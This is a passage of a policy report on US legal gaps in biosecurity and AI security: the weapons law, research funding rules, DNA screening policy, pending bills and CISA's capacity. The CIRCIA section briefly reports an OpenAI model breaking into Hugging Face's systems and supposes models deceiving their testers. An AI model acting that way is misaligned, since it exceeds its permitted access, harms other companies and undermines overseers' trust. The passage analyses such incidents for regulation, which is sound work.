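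The Supreme Court read assistance narrowly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), holding that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use the same services as everyone else. That was a civil case under a different statute, but a developer of a widely available tool would cite it.

A specific warning could change the analysis. Suppose the FBI tells a company that one of its customers is building a weapon, and the company keeps serving that customer. The company would then be knowingly helping, and it could stop by closing the account. A developer that had already published its model's weights would have no account to close. Its only relevant act would be the release, which happened before it knew about the user.

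The Act therefore does not cover careless developers. A company that published a tool despite strong evidence that it was dangerous might be reckless, but section 175 contains no offence of recklessness. Civil liability might apply to some of this conduct, and an appendix to the Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues covers liability for biological risks from AI models. But a lawsuit for damages would usually come after the harm.

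### Can the weapons law prevent an attack?

The Act contains some preventive powers. The Attorney General can obtain a warrant to seize an agent with no apparent peaceful justification, and can seize it without a warrant in an emergency. The government can also ask a civil court to forbid the possession or development of such an agent. The holder must then show a peaceful purpose, so the government doesn't have to prove a plan for an attack.

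Courts can also forbid the "preparation" of a weapons offence, which could stop a user before their conduct amounts to a criminal attempt. Bullock and colleagues discuss preparation only for chemical weapons, but the biological weapons statute covers it too. They found no precedent for using either law to block the release of a technology that others might misuse. The government would still have to connect the developer to a prohibited act, such as knowingly assisting an organisation's weapons project. General fears about a tool would probably not be enough.

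All of these powers depend on somebody noticing the danger. The Act requires no registration, inspection or report, so officials may have nothing to investigate until an informant comes forward or people fall ill. The Select Agent Program has the advantage of regularly producing information about the laboratories it covers. In 2024 it passed 14 security matters to the FBI.

Atanda (2026) points out in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. A functional definition is little help to an officer if nobody can establish what the sample does.

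The threat of life imprisonment may still prevent some attacks by deterring would-be attackers or accomplices. It is least likely to deter an attacker who expects to die or remain anonymous.

### Physical and skill barriers

How much these gaps matter depends partly on how much work remains after an AI model produces a design. If that work is still very difficult, laws that regulate laboratories and materials can prevent a great deal of harm even though they don't cover software.

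The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives some support for this view. In the 1990s the Japanese cult had money and fewer than two dozen technical members, and its attempts at biological weapons failed. CSIS uses the case mainly to show that such projects need far fewer people than the wartime state programmes did. It also reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This suggests that advice is no longer scarce, though answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

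Specialised tools have improved too. Evo 2, a model released in February 2025, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes and can predict whether some mutations are likely to be harmful. CSIS wrote that year that the most advanced systems were still considerably short of making it easy to design new organisms. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that Evo models had designed complete genomes for working viruses that infect only bacteria. This was an advance on what CSIS described, but experts did the work in a well-equipped laboratory, and it did not involve a human pathogen.

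The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* (2026) takes the intermediate view that laboratories, trained staff, equipment and experimental testing "still matter, but they are weakening" as barriers. It describes AI help for inexperienced people as the most immediate danger and AI-assisted pathogen design as the most serious in the long term. The Congressional Research Service's caution that such designs may not work still applies.

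If the Belfer Center is right, governments should probably keep strengthening controls on the physical steps while they develop controls on earlier steps. Waiting for proof that the barriers are gone would be risky, but treating every design as a weapon would burden much useful medicine.

### From a published tool to an unlisted organism

Suppose a privately funded American group trains a biological design tool for medical research and publishes its weights. A stranger in the United States, also without federal funding, uses the tool to design an unlisted organism as a weapon and then makes the organism.

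| Step | Federal rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The group trains the tool | No select agent duty, because there is no agent; no weapons offence, because the purpose is peaceful | Coverage gap |
| The group publishes the weights | Export rules generally exclude published software; the weapons ban would require knowledge of a weapons project | Coverage gap for exports; trigger gap for the ban |
| The stranger designs the organism | The ban applies if the work amounts to an attempt or conspiracy; a court could forbid preparation | Trigger gap: officials need evidence of purpose |
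| The stranger orders genetic material | The November 2026 screening policy binds recipients of federal life sciences funding | Coverage gap |
| The stranger makes the organism | The weapons ban applies in full, but there is no duty to register | Coverage gap in the list; capacity gap in detection |
| Officials find the organism | They can seize it and prosecute, and HHS can list it | Remedy gap if it has already spread |

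Commerce could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to ask the group about the training, but it would first have to identify the group, and nothing has replaced the reporting requirement in the Biden order.

Closing one gap would not necessarily stop this sequence of events. If HHS listed the organism after the first discovery, other laboratories would have to register any copies, but the original design could remain online. If Congress required the group to test its tool before publication, the test might reveal the danger but would not identify the stranger.

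The two laws together are weakest when an organism is new and its maker means no harm. Suppose the stranger is a scientist who makes the same organism to study a disease. The weapons ban no longer applies because the purpose is peaceful, and the organism is still too new to be on the list. The July 2026 research policy would not bind a privately funded scientist either. An accident or a theft could be just as harmful as in the first case, yet no federal biosecurity rule discussed here would require anyone to assess the organism or secure it.

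### Proposals for design tools and data

Most recent proposals would add a control before the physical steps. CSIS proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluate the most capable biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. That would help cover university tools, which a rule aimed at large companies could miss. CSIS also notes that only a handful of design tools have any safeguards. Testing alone does not give CAISI the power to stop a release, and when CSIS wrote, the administration was proposing to cut CAISI's budget.

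The Belfer Center would go further by having government-licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards on frontier models, using safety goals set by the government. This could create the independent checks that American law lacks, although auditors who compete for clients may be tempted to be lenient. The proposal's focus on frontier models is a larger weakness here, since a specialised design tool can be far smaller. Congress would have to define coverage by biological capability as well as size, which would raise the same measurement problems as a functional pathogen rule.

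The Belfer Center also recommends federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a record of each transfer. The licences would be required whether or not an organism was on a list, and would cover domestic buyers, whom export controls leave out. The burden would fall mostly on legitimate laboratories, and its size would depend largely on how narrowly officials defined "sensitive".

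Governments could also control data, because design tools learn from biological examples. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat data as a separate part of prevention, alongside general AI models, biological tools, and the regulation of DNA synthesis and laboratories. Neither the Select Agent Program nor the weapons ban has a licensing system for data. Restrictions would work best on sensitive new data before it is published. Scientists track outbreaks and develop vaccines using public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan, which already hold much of the existing data, so broad restrictions could weaken the defences they were meant to support.

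Congress has so far considered more modest steps. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 4069 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set definitions and standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI. Another bill, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against AI's unintended use for chemical, biological and other threats. The immediate purpose of S. 4069 is to make data easier to use, though its definitions might eventually help a regulator decide which data to protect.

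## Research funding conditions and the screening of DNA orders

The federal government funds much of American biology research and sets many of its safety rules as conditions on grants. Recipients accept these conditions when they take the money, and an agency can suspend or end a grant if the recipient breaks them. The conditions do not bind laboratories that take no federal money.

Funding conditions are attractive to an agency that lacks a suitable statute. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to grants from its requirement to consult the public on new rules, so an agency can act fairly quickly. The agency still needs authority from Congress to spend the money on those terms, and courts expect the terms to be clear.

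### Rules for risky research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued its NIH Guidelines in 1976 for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They now also cover synthetic DNA and RNA. An institution that accepts NIH money for this kind of work must have a biosafety committee to review it. The Guidelines then apply to all such work at the institution, including projects that a private donor pays for. Some companies with no NIH money follow them voluntarily.

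A second set of conditions concerns dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could cause serious harm if misused. The government issued policies on it in 2012 and 2014, and in 2017 added guidance on research that could create pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined these and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy. NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying it out on May 7.

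The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes and by the capability to cause significant harm to society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only has the potential to meet this definition, a federal review body must examine it first. Earlier policies relied on lists of agents, whereas this one relies on researchers to judge the risk of the work itself.

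Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition, and the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the negative answers each year. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and, for up to five years, its eligibility for federal life sciences money.

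Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act. Under that law, a person who knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times its losses, and whistleblowers can bring cases themselves. But the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it so. A court would also consider whether agencies refuse to pay when they learn of violations.

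The policy's coverage depends on who pays for the research and where it takes place. The prohibition applies to federally funded projects. A university that receives federal life sciences money must also look for dangerous projects funded by others and report them every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. An institution with no federal funding has no duties, although the government warns that ignoring the policy may affect its eligibility for later grants and contracts. That warning might influence a start-up that hopes for a defence contract, but probably not a wealthy company.

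In a footnote, the U.S. Government concedes that "additional statutory action is required" to stop this research at all American entities. It adds that an interagency group will explore options for private research. Executive Order 14292 had called for a strategy on such research by November 1, 2025, but more than eight months later officials were still planning to explore options.

The treatment of AI is also limited. The exemption for purely computational work ends when a researcher proposes to make or modify an organism based on a computer design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

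The suspension that began in 2025 has continued after the policy's release. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July 28 notice, says projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements. NIH gave the deadline for agency guidance as 120 days from the policy's issue, or November 17, but another passage in the policy allows 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027.

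### Voluntary screening of DNA orders

A laboratory can order DNA online much as it orders chemicals. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening is one of the few safeguards between a design on a computer and a physical organism.

Companies began screening DNA orders before the government asked them to. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In the following years, private groups developed screening software and suppliers formed consortia. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recounts another alarm in 2006, when somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier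 that had not adequately vetted the buyer.

That year a federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed whether existing law could manage the risks of synthetic DNA. The main result was guidance for suppliers on how to screen orders, which the board recommended and HHS issued in 2010. The law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the first national guidance of its kind in the world.

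The guidance was voluntary, but it was partly meant to help suppliers obey binding laws. Suppliers already had a legal reason under the select agent and export rules to look for material from listed pathogens, but much less reason to look for anything else.

HHS revised the guidance in October 2023. According to the Federal Register notice (2023), screening should eventually cover all sequences known to contribute to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effects, including those from unregulated organisms. Suppliers could still decline to screen. In 2017 the main industry consortium estimated that its members, who commit to screening, accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

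The Biden administration then turned to funding conditions. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which directed agencies to require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework's practices. It also covered benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. OSTP hoped that other research funders would adopt the same requirements, but could not compel them to.

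The framework relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, criticised this and proposed that outside auditors place test orders instead. A supplier's declaration shows that it has a screening system, but not how well the system works.

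### Fifteen months without a replacement

The framework's purchasing requirement was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker* summarises the order's several sensible improvements, including ways to verify that suppliers complied and penalties if they did not. The deadline of August 3, 2025 passed without a new framework.

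The order called for a replacement but did not make clear whether the old framework remained binding until one arrived. The Arms Control Association reports that NIH announced it would adhere to the 2024 version, while other organisations stopped implementing it and waited. Some later writers describe the framework as rescinded, but the HHS web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, said only that agencies would revise or replace it.

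Funding conditions are as easy to disrupt as they are to introduce. In 2025, a supplier deciding whether to pay for better screening could not know what its federally funded customers would need a year later. The administration wanted stricter rules than its predecessor's, but its order probably weakened the existing ones for 15 months.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. The fullest account is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit group that works on nuclear and biological security. Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

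- screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a tool that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers' identities;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the tools and the suppliers. This replaces the self-declaration that Weathers criticised. The penalties match those in the July research policy, so one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

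The policy is also stricter about benchtop machines. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but a machine sold under the new policy must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The requirements phase in over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027, which may be too quick for NIST. Drew Endy of Stanford University told the journal *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in little time, with uncertain funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the journal's report. Endy still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

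#### Who is not covered

Private laboratories, companies and individuals that receive no federal life sciences funding can buy from any supplier. The policy says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found nothing in it that would achieve this. A supplier that sells to customers with and without this funding may choose to screen everyone. One that sells only to customers without it has no duty to follow the policy and saves money by not doing so.

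Likewise, a manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers has to meet the conditions only if it wants to sell to federally funded laboratories. The policy also doesn't cover machines already in use, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about how many there are. 王 reports that the government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require it. Export controls apply to some of the more capable machines, but only when someone sends one abroad.

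Market pressure could reduce these gaps. Universities are important customers, so many suppliers will want certification, and a company that has paid for a screening system may find it simplest to screen every order. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes this will happen. But Weathers points out that the cost of making DNA is falling quickly, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs, and the saving from skipping it becomes more tempting.

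### The work left to universities

Even institutions covered by the rules may struggle to follow them. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), an article by compliance practitioners, identifies three obstacles: unclear definitions of a sequence of concern, overlapping rules, and a lack of capacity to screen and review. University biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals, who also handle chemical safety, animal research and incident response.

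According to the article, some staff respond to unclear rules by flagging harmless genetic material to protect themselves, while others avoid work or discussions that might attract an audit. Many laboratories hold tens of thousands of older DNA samples, often with little documentation, and checking them against a changing list of sequences would take an enormous amount of time. The practitioners fear that universities will satisfy the rules on paper and neglect training and other measures that would improve safety more.

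This perspective article draws on its writers' experience and earlier research rather than a survey, so it cannot show how common each problem is. People who run compliance offices also have a reason to ask for more money for them. Still, the article's account of small offices with many duties is believable, and Esvelt also expects the new policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety staff.

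The November policy, issued a year after the article appeared, deals with part of the complaint. A single list from NIST should make it clearer what counts as a sequence of concern, and certified suppliers will do most of the screening of new orders. But a university facility that makes DNA for other laboratories may have to check its own customers, which the practitioners say such facilities are poorly equipped to do. The July research policy also adds work by requiring universities with federal life sciences money to set up a review committee of at least five qualified people, name an official contact and train researchers every year.

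### Could existing statutes support a general mandate?

Two statutes behind the select agent programme, 42 U.S.C. 262a on health and 7 U.S.C. 8401 on agriculture, might let the government require screening regardless of funding. Weathers calls clearer authorisation from Congress under these laws, or something similar, "essential". That suggests their present wording is a doubtful basis for a mandate, but it doesn't rule one out.

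The select agent rules could support a screening requirement because some genetic material is already a select agent, and suppliers possess and transfer that material when they make and ship it. A supplier can't know whether an order contains listed material unless it checks, so HHS could reasonably treat a duty to check as one of the safeguards against terrorists that the health statute requires. The statute also borrows the weapons law's definition of a biological agent, which includes synthesised components, so HHS could perhaps list more genetic material than it does now. Screening is fairly cheap, so a challenger would struggle to present a screening requirement as a question of vast economic significance.

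On the narrower reading, the same words do not authorize a general mandate. The powers cover only listed agents and toxins, and nearly all DNA orders contain neither. A rule that made every supplier identify every customer would mostly regulate sales of harmless material. The statute would also not cover many sequences of concern, because they come from unlisted organisms even though they contribute to disease. Nor would it cover benchtop synthesizers, which are neither agents nor toxins. HHS has had its power since 2002 but chose to issue guidance in 2010 and again in 2023, so it has no past practice of imposing such a mandate to cite in court.

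The narrower reading is probably right about a general mandate, but it allows a limited one. HHS could require every American supplier to check orders for material from listed agents and refuse to send it to unregistered customers. The Agriculture Department could issue a matching rule for animal and plant diseases. These rules would apply to private buyers and to suppliers outside the November policy, and would mostly explain how to comply with an existing ban. They would do little about newly designed organisms, where AI matters most. Customer checks on every order and duties on machine makers would need new legislation.

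### The mandate in S. 3741

S. 3741, the Cotton and Klobuchar bill before the U.S. Congress, would supply that legislation. Section 4 would give the Commerce Department a year to issue regulations for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes or resells synthesis equipment there. These suppliers would have to screen for listed sequences of concern and verify their customers, regardless of who funds those customers. Commerce would also have to set up audits and random test orders.

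| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded buyer | Must use a certified supplier, if the money is for life sciences | Must use a compliant supplier, whatever the federal money is for |
| Privately funded buyer | No duty | No duty, but its supplier must screen |
| Supplier with only private customers | No duty | Must screen |
| Maker of benchtop synthesizers | Must meet conditions to sell to federally funded buyers | Must follow the screening rules to sell in the United States |
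| Owner of a machine already in use | No duty to replace it | No duty under the screening rules |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding | Civil damages and court orders |

The Attorney General could sue suppliers that break the screening rules. An individual could owe up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000, and both limits would rise with inflation. A court could also order the violation to stop. A large supplier could afford the damages, so a court order or the loss of its approved status might matter more. The penalty clause covers the suppliers' duties but not the separate rule on what federally funded buyers may purchase.

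The bill's central duties are mandatory, since Commerce "shall" require screening, customer checks and audits. Other parts are optional. Commerce *may* run the system for comparing orders across suppliers or choose an independent organisation to do so, its fast procedure for adding new sequences *may* include automated methods, and the Attorney General *may* sue. The bill could be criticised for these options, but the criticism has limited force because they do not include the central duties, and discretion over whether to sue is normal in American law.

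The bill has more serious weaknesses. Suppliers would have no new duties until Commerce finished its regulations, and nothing would happen automatically if Commerce missed its deadline, as OSTP missed one in 2025. The screening duty also depends on a list of sequences, so a newly designed one would be covered only after somebody recognised the danger. The bill tries to address this by having NIST develop ways to judge new sequences and research models that predict what a sequence does. A smaller drafting problem is that the enforcement clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist.

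The new regulations would replace earlier federal screening guidelines that are voluntary. The 2023 HHS guidance is clearly voluntary, but the November policy is less clearly so because federally funded buyers have to obey it. If that policy stayed in force, suppliers might face two sets of federal rules unless Congress or the White House combined them.

Much of the industry wants screening to be mandatory. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already screen would benefit from a rule that imposes the same cost on their competitors. That is a reason to look carefully at who writes the standards, even if these suppliers are right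 about the danger.

In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. They expect a broadly similar result in the United States. These figures depend heavily on guesses about how often attacks would happen without screening, so they are better evidence that screening is cheap than of the exact size of its benefits.

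A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It also wants the duties to cover all resellers and sales to foreign customers, and NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences.

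### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom published screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. The guidance is voluntary, so British suppliers are in roughly the same position as American suppliers were after the 2010 HHS guidance.

The European Commission chose a different legal basis in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would put duties directly on companies selling synthetic DNA and similar products in the European Union. Because the duties would apply to sellers, they would cover a private buyer's order in the same way as a public university's. S. 3741 takes a similar approach. The disadvantage of the European route is that it is slower, since the European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it binds anyone, whereas the White House could issue its policy alone.

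American funding conditions may still have some effect abroad. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories has to meet those conditions, and Hopkins argues that this could spread screening through economic incentives instead of treaties. The incentive is strongest for large exporters, since a small supplier that serves only its own country's laboratories has no American sales to lose.

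## Powers that agencies lack the staff, information or mandate to use

A legal power that suits a threat can still fail because the agency that holds it lacks information or staff, or isn't sure the job is its own. All three problems affect the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA defends civilian federal networks and helps the companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure protect themselves.

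### A reporting law that is waiting for its rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 so the government would learn of serious cyberattacks on private companies. A covered company will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can subpoena a company that fails to report. But the Act leaves CISA to define which companies and incidents are covered, so nobody has to report until a final rule takes effect.

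In April 2024, CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule that would affect an estimated 316,244 entities, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for a final version and then aimed for September 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The law firm Wiley wrote that month, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks.

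The CIRCIA rule was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). A witness at a House hearing on December 2 said the Act had not been implemented (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

A lapse in Homeland Security's funding in mid-February 2026 caused part of the delay, and CISA postponed a series of public meetings on the rule from the spring to June. The rule was also hard to draft because many companies had asked for a narrower one that matched their other reporting duties. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats the June meetings as a sign of what CISA might change. The government has not published the draft final rule, so the 2024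 proposal is the best available guide to its scope.

### Would the rule cover an AI incident?

The proposal defines a substantial incident mainly by its effects, such as a serious loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, a disruption of its business, or unauthorised access to its data through a compromised supplier. The definition applies whether a person or an AI system caused these effects, so the rule would avoid the difficulty of applying computer-crime law to a model that acts on its own.

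Coverage of AI companies is less certain. AI is not one of the government's 16 recognised critical infrastructure sectors, although some groups have lobbied for its inclusion. But information technology is, and the proposal covers any company in a sector that is too large to count as a small business, so the leading AI developers would almost certainly be covered. Smaller ones would have to meet a specific test, such as supplying information technology to the federal government.

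CIRCIA did not require anyone to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because there was no final rule. If the 2024 proposal had been in force, the duty would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face, which would have had to report if it was large enough and the intrusion was substantial. Some of its customers might also have had to report if the model had reached their private data.

OpenAI's model broke in, and OpenAI presumably knew the most about why. But it would have had no duty to report harm to another company's systems, only a substantial incident affecting its own. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, but another developer might not.

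The proposal would also cover some incidents at AI laboratories but not others. If a hacker copied the weights of a frontier model, a covered developer would probably have to report the theft as a serious loss of confidentiality. If the developer's staff found that a model was deceiving its testers or giving customers dangerous advice on biology, the developer would have nothing to report, because no computer system would have been compromised. CIRCIA could therefore provide useful information about stolen models but little about models that are dangerous in their developers' hands.

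CISA released a more detailed form for voluntary reports on November 9. According to Mascellino, it asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. Those categories don't separate a human hacker from an AI system that uses the same techniques without instructions. CISA would need another question to tell them apart, which would be cheap to add and not require a new law.

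Even a perfect incident report would only give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) information. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) doesn't let CISA order a private company to repair its systems or switch off a model.

### A third fewer staff

The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) reproduces the most useful official figures on CISA's staff, which come from the federal personnel office. Two other sources cover the months between those figures. One is a chart in the record of a January 2026 House hearing, described in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026). The other is the *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala* (2026), who was then CISA's acting director.

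| Date | CISA staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2024 | 3,395 | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | 3,387 | CyberScoop |
| End of September 2025 | 3,178 | Congressional Research Service |
| Mid-December 2025 | 2,389 | CyberScoop |
| February 2026 | 2,341 | Gottumukkala |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 | Congressional Research Service |

CISA lost 33 per cent of its staff in 18 months. By comparison, the combined workforce of 22 major federal agencies fell by just over 11 per cent between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO (2026).

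The September 2025 figure probably makes the decline look later than it was. According to press reports, about 1,000 people had left or gone off active duty by mid-2025. Many federal employees had accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll for some months, and GAO found that most departures across government came in the second half of 2025, as those periods ended. A reviewer who relies on a headcount should therefore check how many of the people counted are still working.

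CISA's workload grew over the same period. The June 2026 executive order on AI gave it several new tasks, and the reporting rule will bring it many incident reports. CISA and the FBI have also been helping utilities deal with cyberattacks that affected at least 12 states, and some officials suspect the attacks are linked to Iran, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

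The administration's plans for CISA look contradictory. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would fund 2,865 positions, 867 fewer than in 2025, yet the acting director, Nick Andersen, plans to hire about 330 people. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has spoken of roughly 600. The two can mostly be reconciled, because so many funded positions were empty. The request would still leave room for 580 more people than CISA had in March:

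2,865 − 2,285 = 580

CISA could therefore lose the positions and still do nearly all of the hiring, but it would remain well below its 2024 size. By September it was preparing to hire about 250 people, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Mullin expects the rebuilding to take about a year, possibly longer, after the Senate confirms a director (MeriTalk, 2026). House appropriators want to give CISA about $400 million more than the administration requested, but neither chamber had passed the bill when Nextgov/FCW reported on it in August.

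CISA may still be able to do its job with a smaller staff. Gottumukkala told the January hearing that the agency had "the required staff", and a Republican subcommittee chairman praised it for doing more with less. In February 2026, after most of the departures, CISA also issued a binding directive telling federal agencies to deal with network equipment that its makers no longer support. But Gottumukkala would not say whether CISA had ever studied how many staff it needs. He also gave its attrition rate for the year as 7.5 per cent, but the number of staff had fallen by 29 per cent, so his figure must leave out most of the departures.

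The funding lapse gives a better idea of how CISA operates when it is short of staff. Gottumukkala planned to keep 888 of 2,341 employees at work. They could respond to imminent threats and run the operations centre, but CISA would stop strategic planning and stop developing new guidance and technical tools. An agency short of staff for other reasons may well make similar choices, first dropping the work that would prepare it for a new kind of threat.

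### Who does what under the June 2026 directives

President Trump issued two documents on AI security in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published on June 2, deals mainly with cybersecurity and access to frontier models. A companion memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI in the national security agencies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the resulting division of work. Horizon places technical specialists in government offices, so it has an interest in describing a shortage of them, but its account of the tasks follows the two documents closely.

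| Agency | Main tasks | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and sets priorities for fixing them; co-leads the cyber benchmark and the early access framework | Companies take part voluntarily |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; helps companies protect their technology | Companies take part voluntarily |
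| CISA | Issues directives on cyber defence; helps others get AI security tools; co-leads the benchmark | Civilian federal agencies must obey the directives |
| Commerce | Advises on the benchmark and the framework | Nobody |
| Energy | Provides secure computing and an AI test range | Government bodies only |
| Defense | Strengthens its own systems; reviews its rules on autonomous weapons | The department itself |
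| Justice | Gives priority to prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime | Everyone, under existing criminal law |

Apart from the criminal law, the binding parts of the two documents apply to the government itself, and the parts that need something from AI companies are voluntary by design. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the order's text rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access and some in the industry wanted 14, but the White House settled on 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

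Officials had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Neither document mentions the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, so the agency with the strongest power over a developer had no task. Yet Commerce sent its export letter to Anthropic ten days after the order. The pressure therefore came from an agency with no assigned role in deciding which models were dangerous, while the agencies that had been given tasks could ask for cooperation. A developer could reasonably be unsure which agency it needed to satisfy.

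Responsibility for testing is also disputed. CAISI, Commerce's AI testing office, has agreements with frontier developers and a mandate that includes cyber and biological risks, but the order gave its parent agency, NIST, only an advisory role. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. The NSA is a sensible choice for cyber tests because it has some of the government's best technical staff in that field, but it is a less obvious choice for biology. Horizon suggests that the Energy Department's national laboratories could do some of the biological testing.

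In October 2026 the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to a Washington Examiner report that month. This gave AI security a single prominent coordinator, which the June documents had not done. But a task force doesn't acquire powers that Congress gave to other officials. Export orders must still come from Commerce, and directives to civilian agencies must still come from CISA. The director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and has no general power to regulate AI companies. Clayton may be able to decide which agency acts first, but he could not make the voluntary framework compulsory.

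### Biotechnology has no sector of its own

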